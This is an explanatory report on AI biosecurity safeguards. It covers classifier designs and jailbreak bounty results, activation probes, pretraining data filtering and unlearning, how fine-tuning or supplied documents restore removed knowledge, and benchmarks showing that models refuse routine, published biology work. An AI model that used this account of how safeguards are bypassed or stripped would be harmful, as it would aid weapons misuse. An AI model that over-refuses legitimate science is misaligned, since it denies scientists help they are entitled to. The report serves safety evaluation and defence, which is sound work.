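An expert team may also need only a few answers, and ASL-3 was not designed for expert teams. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not extended its classifiers to all the uses that could contribute to a novel weapon. It worried that doing so would slow valuable life sciences research, and was unsure whether any way of making the risk from such uses very low would do society more good than harm. Some of its smaller models had no such classifiers. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, remained under ASL-2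 because Anthropic judged that it could give little help even to an attacker with full access.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The classifiers take their name from a constitution, which here means a written list of what users may and may not get from the model. For Opus 4, Anthropic divided uses into three classes: prohibited, clearly permissible, and permissible but relevant to the threat. The third class contains the questions a crude filter would get wrong. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the simple example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

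Claude then uses the constitution to write many synthetic requests and answers for every class. Anthropic translates some of these into other languages and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise forbidden content in unfamiliar forms. It adds harmless questions supplied by a contractor to reduce false positives. Finally, it trains one classifier to screen what users send and another to screen what the model writes.

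This method does not require thousands of real conversations with would-be attackers, few of which exist. Anthropic can also update the classifiers easily by changing the rules and generating new examples. But if the rules leave out a route to a weapon, the examples probably will too.

The best-known results for the first version come from two different systems. In the first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised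 the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. Computation rose by 23.7%.

The drop to 4.4% shows that the classifiers stopped most known kinds of attack, but not whether any of the roughly 440 attacks that got through would work on question after question. A public challenge in February 2025 tested this more directly. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 of them got past the first question, spending about 3,700 hours in all. The system held for five days before four participants got answers to all eight. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It later estimated that the four had needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average.

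The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal use it would have tried to block each method it discovered. But a real attacker could keep trying for longer than a week.

#### How useful a jailbroken answer is

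Anthropic also checked how much the successful jailbreaks revealed. Its graders gave each answer points for specific details that an unguarded model often provides, such as a temperature or a purification step. Across the eight questions, the jailbroken answers earned about 69% as many points as the unguarded ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that jailbreaks damage the model's abilities, but acknowledges that participants had no reason to improve an answer once it passed. The company also describes the unguarded scores as consistently much higher, but on the second question the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points and the unguarded ones 4.4.

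A small uplift trial gives better evidence. Anthropic asked 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had Claude without safeguards, and eight had Claude with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert tester's jailbreak for them. The group using Claude without safeguards did significantly better than both others, while the jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group. This jailbreak therefore seems to have made the model much less useful. But groups of eight are too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the jailbroken model, and the jailbreak group had technical problems, for which it received an extra day. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks reduce the model's usefulness as much.

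### Judging the whole exchange

The first version screened questions and answers separately. In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that it could miss exchanges in which the question and answer each looked harmless alone. They replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which checks the question and then keeps scoring the question and answer together as the model writes. To compare the designs, they counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the separate filters and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

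The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the separate filters, so the researchers put a model that needs less computation in front of it. This first model screens everything and passes doubtful exchanges to the stronger one. It can flag far more than a filter that refuses users directly, because a flag only triggers a second check. The first stage used about a third as much computation as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the two together used about 43% as much as running the stronger model on everything (33% for the first stage and 10% for the second). The first stage made up 77% of the total, so any further large saving had to come from there.

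#### Probes

To make the first stage almost free, Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's activations into a score. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token, a word or part of a word. At token *t*, the probe's score is

*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*,

where *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations, *W* is a list of weights learned in training and *b* is a constant. A high score means that the exchange is probably harmful. The main model has already computed the activations in order to write its answer, so the probe only has to multiply and add. The researchers estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

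Such a probe is difficult to train because each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score while the model is still writing. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph, and the second then turns to weapons. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that paragraph as harmless in the second exchange, and would push its score for the paragraph towards 50% in both.

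The researchers made two changes. They averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not set off an alarm, and gave each position in the exchange a weight of

*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*),

where *z̄*ₜ is the averaged score, the sum runs over all scored positions in the exchange, and *τ* controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions with low scores then count for very little in training, so the probe can call the opening paragraph harmless at almost no cost. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily, as it should, because in use a single alarm can cut off the rest of an answer. Each change reduced the success rate of attacks, and the two together worked best.

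In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. On about 7,000 exchanges recorded from human testers, this combination stopped more attacks than a pair of ordinary classifiers did. The probe and the classifier agreed less closely than the two ordinary classifiers did, so one more often caught what the other missed. This is direct evidence that layered safeguards can fail partly independently, although the researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same test data, which may slightly overstate the results.

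#### How much better the new version is

The table compares the four designs. The first row is a later build of the original two-filter design, and its computation is set to 100.

| Design | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
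| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to computation when it protects Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

Most of the reported fall in refusals came before the new design. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in early 2025 to 0.05%, but the later build of the two-filter design had already reached 0.073%. Two of the intermediate systems also refused slightly less than the final one. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, in which the system scores real traffic without acting on it. The figure is a share of all traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with biology, so it doesn't measure how often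 the system stops biologists.

The gain in robustness is plausible but uncertain, because testers found so few high-risk vulnerabilities. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, they would have found at most one about 48% of the time had the final system been no harder to break than the two-stage system, and about 12% of the time had it been no harder to break than the two-filter design. The questions, the rewards and the model behind the safeguards also varied between tests.

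The paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions, which is also the usual definition. The vulnerability that testers found after 30 hours worked on at least six of the eight, so it probably qualifies. Anthropic states that no one has discovered a universal jailbreak for the final system, which is true if universal means that a method works on all eight questions.

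A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks that other testers find. No participant found one that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort.

### Finding and closing the gaps

Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to get past its classifiers, so it also uses other methods to find them. The most productive seems to be its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. The reward has to be high enough that someone with a working method would rather report it than sell it. In May 2025 Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000, depending on quality. The top reward came to $520 an hour for a tester who needed 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak. By February 2026, Anthropic had raised the maximum to $45,000, and an average of more than 100 people were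 taking part each month.

Anthropic also pays threat intelligence firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. The firms look for leaked access keys as well, since an attacker with a key from a customer exempt from the classifiers would not need a jailbreak. Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak for its guarded models. The firms found none in private spaces either, though Anthropic acknowledges that they may have failed to get into the right ones.

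When someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic can ask a language model to write many variations on it and retrain the classifier on them. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, using the first half to generate training examples and the second half, which testers had written later, to measure the result. The success rate of attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. The retrained classifier also blocked 21.5% of one set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%, so each quick fix may block more legitimate questions.

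In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had fixed all the jailbreaks found by bounty hunters and other testers except the most recent, but more slowly than it had hoped. Delays matter because an attacker might find the same method independently and use it until it is fixed. In 2025, the company had predicted that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would exist on at most 10% to 20% of days. Even that would give an attacker 6 to 12 days of help over a 60-day project, and a patient attacker could save questions for those days. As far as Anthropic knows, such jailbreaks have been available less often than it predicted.

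In May 2025, Anthropic called offline monitoring, the scanning of conversations after the model has answered, "an important backstop". Nine months later, the company had de-emphasised it because it was not "actionable enough to prioritize". The change probably leaves Anthropic more dependent on people choosing to report what they find, which an attacker would not do.

### Biology safeguards at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

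OpenAI starts from nearly the same threat model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a novice who keeps probing for help with a known pathogen and needs repeated troubleshooting. OpenAI therefore worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of safeguards, and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make a long project difficult. To test these measures, it developed three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and shared them only with selected outside reviewers.

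The first layer is refusal training. OpenAI trains the model separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. In OpenAI's tests without the classifiers, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 97.8% of harmless ones, down from 98.9%. For users it considers high-risk, OpenAI can switch on a stricter setting in which Astra refuses a wider range of dual-use questions.

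Two further models then check each conversation. A fast topical classifier determines whether the text concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. OpenAI therefore uses the topic filter to choose which conversations to examine, and a model that can assess more than the topic to decide what to block. The first stage of Anthropic's system, by contrast, looks for signs of a jailbreak or harmful content. OpenAI has also begun to use activation classifiers, which work on the same principle as Anthropic's probes. In higher-risk uses, they can pause an answer partway through while a separate check determines whether it may continue.

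OpenAI also acts against accounts. A user who reaches a certain level of risk may face closer review, tighter restrictions, loss of access to the most capable biology features, or a ban. For companies that build products on its models, OpenAI provides an identifier for each end user, so it can restrict one person without cutting off the product's other users.

Without its filters, Astra refused 97.3% of a set of high-risk biology jailbreak attempts, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had generated the attempts to defeat its older models, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score is lower than it would be on a neutral set. OpenAI took half of the attempts from an attacking model that it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise familiar attacks. The cheaper models in the same family refused fewer attempts (85.8% for GPT-6 Sol and 73.8% for GPT-6 Luna), so their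 filters have more to catch.

SecureBio's test of Astra with safeguards was less encouraging. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. Some of the roughly 17% it missed may be requests that OpenAI's policy allows and SecureBio's does not, and SecureBio has noted that answers to such requests vary a good deal in how risky they are.

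Four private organisations also tried to jailbreak Astra. Unlike ordinary users, they were told which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required the model to give forbidden help and still work well. One part of OpenAI's own automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). Computing time is hard to compare with the hours that Anthropic's human testers spent, so the published figures do not show which company's biology safeguards are stronger.

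Google DeepMind's public commitments are more general. The company promises security and deployment measures for models that reach its uplift level, but it does not specify a kind of filter or an acceptable error rate. Outsiders therefore cannot use these commitments to compare Gemini's protection with that of Claude or Astra.

### The effort outside testers need

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. In February 2026, UK AISI reported that automated testing could still defeat the best-defended systems. But Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. In one comparison, UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the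 expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

The improvement is uneven, even within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took testers about 5 hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. This gap is consistent with developers' decision to concentrate their strongest defences on biology. A good result in biology is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model resists misuse elsewhere. The speaker and UK AISI both attribute the progress mainly to how much a company invests in its defences, as greater capability does not by itself make a model harder to jailbreak.

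Five hours is much less than the 30 hours it took to find the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's latest system, but the figures are not directly comparable. UK AISI's testers are specialists, bounty participants vary in skill, and each test uses different questions and defines success differently. All these times also come from people who are good at breaking AI systems. A novice might need far longer or never succeed, but that helps only if the developer blocks a working jailbreak before it spreads.

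## Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Refusal training and classifiers are meant to stop a model from revealing dangerous knowledge, but they leave that knowledge in the model. A developer can also use a topic filter earlier, during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of it. If the filter removes documents about weapons before the model is trained on them, a jailbreak can extract much less dangerous knowledge.

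### From a definition to a trained model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe the whole procedure for biology. To define the hazardous material, they used 24,453 documents that accompany the WMDP benchmark instead of collecting real weapons instructions. A language model then extracted key terms from these documents to make a blocklist.

The first filter, a word search that takes little computation, flagged any document with at least two terms from the list, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A stronger filter, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, can then check the flagged documents and clear those that only look hazardous. Running it took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

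The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text and others on the same total amount of filtered text. The strict filter removed everything the word search flagged. The looser one added the classifier for the last phase of pretraining, which uses more specialised text, and replaced the removed documents with ones the classifier had cleared. In that phase the strict filter removed 9.36% of documents and the looser one 4.96%. The classifier therefore cleared almost half of what the word search had flagged, which is a rough measure of how much harmless science a blocklist discards.

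The researchers tested the models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on general knowledge and on WMDP's biology questions. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a second version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

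The unfiltered model answered only about 50% of the original WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 90% for Grok 4.6. The study shows that filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of a modestly capable model, which is easier than keeping it out of a frontier model.

### Anthropic's experiment and filtering by token

Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several classifiers for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models with and without the flagged text. The best filter reduced accuracy on hazardous WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the score above the 25% expected from guessing (8.7 points before and 5.8 after). Scores on chemistry,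 biology, code and prose did not fall significantly. But even the unfiltered model scored not far above chance on the hazardous questions, so the experiment provides little evidence of how filtering would affect a capable model.

The experiment also showed that choosing a filter is hard. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at sorting test documents written by language models. But when the researchers used it as a second check behind a smaller classifier, the resulting model answered hazardous questions slightly better than one trained without a filter. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A developer may therefore have to train a model to find out whether a filter works, and a mistake remains until the next model is trained. By contrast, a developer can quickly retrain a classifier used with a deployed model.

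Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only a few sentences are hazardous, and it misses hazardous sentences in documents that are otherwise harmless. Models can learn from such scattered text, as the early language model GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases in English pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. In one version, the model could read a flagged token but did not learn to predict it. In the other, they replaced the token with a placeholder. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

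When placeholders replaced the filtered tokens, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. The fraction was about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered instead. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They also scored slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, the related subject that a developer would most want to preserve.

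Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. This is encouraging for frontier developers, though their models are far larger than those tested.

One worry about filtering is that a model might need to know a subject to recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with placeholders learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model. Models trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models had trouble telling one medical field from another, which is a drawback if a developer wants to allow one and refuse the other.

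### Unlearning and its record

The alternative is unlearning, which changes a finished model's parameters to remove knowledge. It is much cheaper than training a new model, and a developer can use it after discovering a danger late. One well-known method, RMU, trains the model until hazardous text produces random activity inside it, while it still processes harmless text as before. Another, circuit breaking, redirects the internal activity that hazardous text normally causes.

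Unlearning has mostly failed to withstand fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues wrote in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that a few steps of fine-tuning could undo existing methods. They proposed a new method, TAR, and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR because later studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

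In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biology texts for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, so a company that adapted a circuit-broken model for its own use could remove the protection by accident. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

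Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text it took to bring a protected 1.8-billion-parameter model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Protection | Text needed to undo it (RMU = 1) |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Filtering documents | 1.5 |
| Filtering tokens, without placeholders | 3 |
| Filtering tokens, with placeholders | 13 |

By this measure, document filtering was only slightly harder to undo than unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, but they used a different unlearning method, larger models and a narrower subject. Filtering's advantage over unlearning is well supported, but its size depends heavily on the experiment.

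#### The price of an attack

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 10,000-step attack of this kind on the *Deep Ignorance* model costs about $50 in computing time. The estimate assumes that 10,000 steps are enough to restore the lost knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues report that their models still resisted at that point, so a full recovery could cost more. Because the computation for each token grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, the same attack on a model 100 times as large would cost about $5,000, which a serious group could afford.

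Besides money, an attacker needs suitable texts and some skill in machine learning, though the skill may soon matter less. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists helping people remove safeguards from open biological models as one way language models could add to the danger.

### Removable modules and marked sentences

Filtering produces a model with a fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants a second version for virologists has to train it separately. To avoid this, Roland and colleagues propose a method called GRAM, which adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology modules always learn from them, while the rest of the model learns from only some of them. The developer can later delete these modules to remove most of the model's knowledge of virology.

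The researchers tested GRAM on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and one training run was enough to produce models with all 16 combinations of the four subjects. GRAM also worked far better than filtering when only some of the sensitive texts were labeled, as they would be in practice. A developer could keep the full model on its own servers and publish the parameters without the modules.

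GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the attack used about 0.5 million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attacker to recover some of the knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the tests measured how well the models predicted text, which may not match their performance on real tasks. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

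*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the training data and putting a special marker before each one, so that the model learns which knowledge it must refuse to share. This avoids damaging the model's knowledge of related science. But Chen and colleagues had already pointed out that a model trained with such markers still learns the harmful material, and a jailbreak may bring it out. This weakness is serious for open-weight models, because their users can fine-tune away refusals.

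### Viral sequences in biological models

Some biological AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Developers usually publish the models' parameters, and leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data has become the standard safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral sequences, as well as sequences from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Not all developers do this. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models whose training data include human pathogens, and rates the risk as low because the models analyse sequences and do not generate them.

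Excluding data does reduce a model's ability at first. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that it made Evo 2 worse at predicting the sequences and properties of human viruses. Two teams then tested whether the effect lasted by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version on viral sequences that anyone can obtain.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that the effect of training Evo 2 on viruses depended on how closely those viruses were related to the ones it was tested on. After less than an hour of training on one chip, the model could predict the sequence of a virus it had never seen about as well as it predicted harmless DNA, provided that it had trained on others from the same genus. When the researchers left out a whole genus, the model improved only partly in one case and not significantly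 in the other. Longer training also made it better at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses, raising the correlation with laboratory measurements from 0.03 to 0.16, close to that of a protein model trained without exclusions. That correlation is still weak, so the exclusion had removed only a modest ability.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning on other human viruses would help Evo 2 identify mutations that let the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model's score rose from about 0.5 to 0.59. The specialised program EVEscape scored 0.8. An attacker would therefore get better results on this task from EVEscape than from fine-tuning Evo 2, so excluding data from one model's training offers little protection while a better tool is freely available.

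Neither team could compare the repaired Evo 2 with a version trained on everything, because no such version existed. Maiwald and colleagues made such a comparison with protein models, training five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Exclusion made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost ability, for less than $80 even at the largest size. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

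The average loss also hid large differences between viruses. A single family accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's loss in predicting sequences, and for some other families the model's ability to predict the effects of mutations hardly changed. The researchers trained each model only once and did not measure anyone's ability to cause harm, so a lower score on viral proteins doesn't show that the risk of an attack is lower.

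More hopefully, when Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some virus families from the training data, the models got worse mainly on those families, and training on other viruses did not make up for the missing data. This fits the weak transfer between genera that Wei and colleagues found. If dangerous new data were kept out of public databases, an attacker might be unable to repair a model trained without them. Excluding sequences that are already in public databases only slows attackers down, as GovAI also concludes.

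### How the knowledge can return

An attacker can restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model or, more simply, by supplying the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, each answered in the abstract of a published paper. Filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Models with circuit breaking, an unlearning method, often failed even with the abstract, which is an advantage of unlearning over filtering. Combining filtering with circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than either alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

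A search tool can automatically supply documents to a model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model then adds little, because a person could use the same tool. This argument is good when the documents contain plain facts, but weaker when they are technical papers that a novice could find and not understand, since explaining such papers is one of the things language models do best.

A capable model might also work out what the filter removed. It cannot deduce the result of an experiment it has never read about, but it may reconstruct a procedure from general chemistry and cell biology. The protein models offer limited evidence that a lost ability can return without the excluded data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it recovered 63% of its lost ability to predict mutations in viral proteins on one set of tests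 and 33% on another. The language models in these experiments were too small to show how much a frontier model could reconstruct by reasoning. Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, expects that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

Filtering more widely would make reconstruction harder, but it would also remove useful biology. Black and colleagues warn that limiting what models know about viruses could slow vaccine design, which matters most during an epidemic. Anthropic adds that some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

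### Open-weight models and their evaluation

Data filtering is an extra layer behind the classifiers when a model runs only on the developer's servers, but it may be the main safeguard for an open-weight model, because users can discard any classifier that comes with the model and fine-tune away its refusals. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of the open-weight model it released that year. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the frontier developers who mentioned such filtering explained precisely what they had removed or how they had tested the effect. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company's filter resembles the one in *Deep Ignorance* or the weaker one in Anthropic's experiment.

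Filtering also changes what a capability evaluation measures, because evaluators can switch off a classifier but not a data filter. A filtered model may score low because it lacks the knowledge, and a developer could reasonably use that score to argue that the model falls below a capability threshold. For an open-weight model, this argument is sound only if the score stays low after evaluators give the model relevant documents and a search tool, and fine-tune it on the missing material with a budget that a real attacker might have.

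Evaluators should also choose questions developed independently of the filter. In *Deep Ignorance*, the blocklist came from documents that accompany the WMDP benchmark, and most of the test questions came from WMDP itself. A filter built this way may lower the model's WMDP score more than it lowers the model's ability to help with laboratory problems that the benchmark does not cover.

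## The cost to legitimate users, and access for vetted ones

Strict safeguards mostly burden biologists and security engineers, because their ordinary work resembles what the filters are designed to detect. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware on using frontier models for bioengineering in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration." American Wetware partnered with LatchBio to build a test of such safeguards.

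Developers' own figures often reveal little about how much these safeguards hinder legitimate users, because the figures cover either all traffic or only dangerous questions. In 2026, outside researchers published several benchmarks that contain both legitimate and dangerous requests.

### Routine work and hidden hazards

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 107 tasks written by 14 specialists. The 61 routine tasks come from published research, although many mention viruses or toxins. In one, the agent has to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, much as someone developing an antivenom would. The 46 red-team tasks are fictional and look harmless until the agent examines an attached file. In one, the agent has to plan the production of an unnamed protein, and only the sequence in the file reveals that the protein is a toxin.

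The researchers tested ten models from four developers in 16 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness (the software that lets the model read files and run tools). Each configuration attempted every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than red-team ones, so someone who hid a hazard in a file would usually have been less likely to be refused than a scientist who openly described legitimate work.

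Most of the refusals were API-level blocks. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. These blocks may not all come from classifiers. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* acknowledges that the benchmark could not separate the classifiers' performance from other effects of a provider's system.

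Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that safeguards react to the wording of a request, such as "pathogen" in a routine task or "protein expression" in a red-team one. But both rates would also rise together if some developers made all their safeguards stricter than others did, whatever triggered the refusals. Better evidence for the wording explanation is that the routine tasks drew more refusals than the red-team tasks, since the routine tasks contain more alarming words but are less dangerous. This gap in refusals also widened as the tasks moved from organisms that need little containment to more dangerous ones.

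The researchers also tested whether the agents would catch more hazards if asked to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and the Grok models caught 14.5% to 19.6% of the hidden hazards this way, compared with 13% when told to do the work. However, GPT-5.5 itself also rejected 20% of the routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. Asking it to look for danger seems to have made it more likely to reject tasks in general. The researchers call these estimates preliminary because the filters blocked so many requests that they had few model decisions to study.

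Even a perfect system might refuse some routine tasks. Wintermute and colleagues chose work that scientific journals had already published, so a model that refuses it applies a stricter standard than the journals did. Some people may want that stricter standard in a chatbot open to anyone, but fewer would want it in a service restricted to verified scientists.

### Why a refusal rate misranks models

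*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when the subject of a request is in plain view. It put each of 141 prompts about protein design and related computing tasks to 19 models five times. The prompts form 47 sets of three, and only the target protein changes within a set. The benign version concerns a human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous organism such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

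On refusal rate alone, Kimi K2.6 looks like the safest model. But it refused 91.5% of the benign prompts and 95.3% of the dual-use ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Youden's J measures how well a model makes this distinction:

*J* = true positive rate − false positive rate.

The true positive rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, or 100% minus its false negative rate. A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones has a *J* of 1. A model that refuses everything, refuses nothing or refuses at random has a *J* of 0. A negative *J* means that the model refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

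| Model | All prompts refused | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 100% | 76.6% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 100% | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.00 |

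At these rates, if Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 each received 100 dual-use prompts and 100 benign ones, Kimi would refuse about 95 of the dual-use prompts and 92 of the benign ones, and Grok would refuse about 82 and 3. Kimi would refuse more than twice as many prompts in total, but about 89 of its 102 extra refusals would be of benign prompts. Grok 4.20 has the highest *J* of all 19 models even though it ranks seventh by refusal rate.

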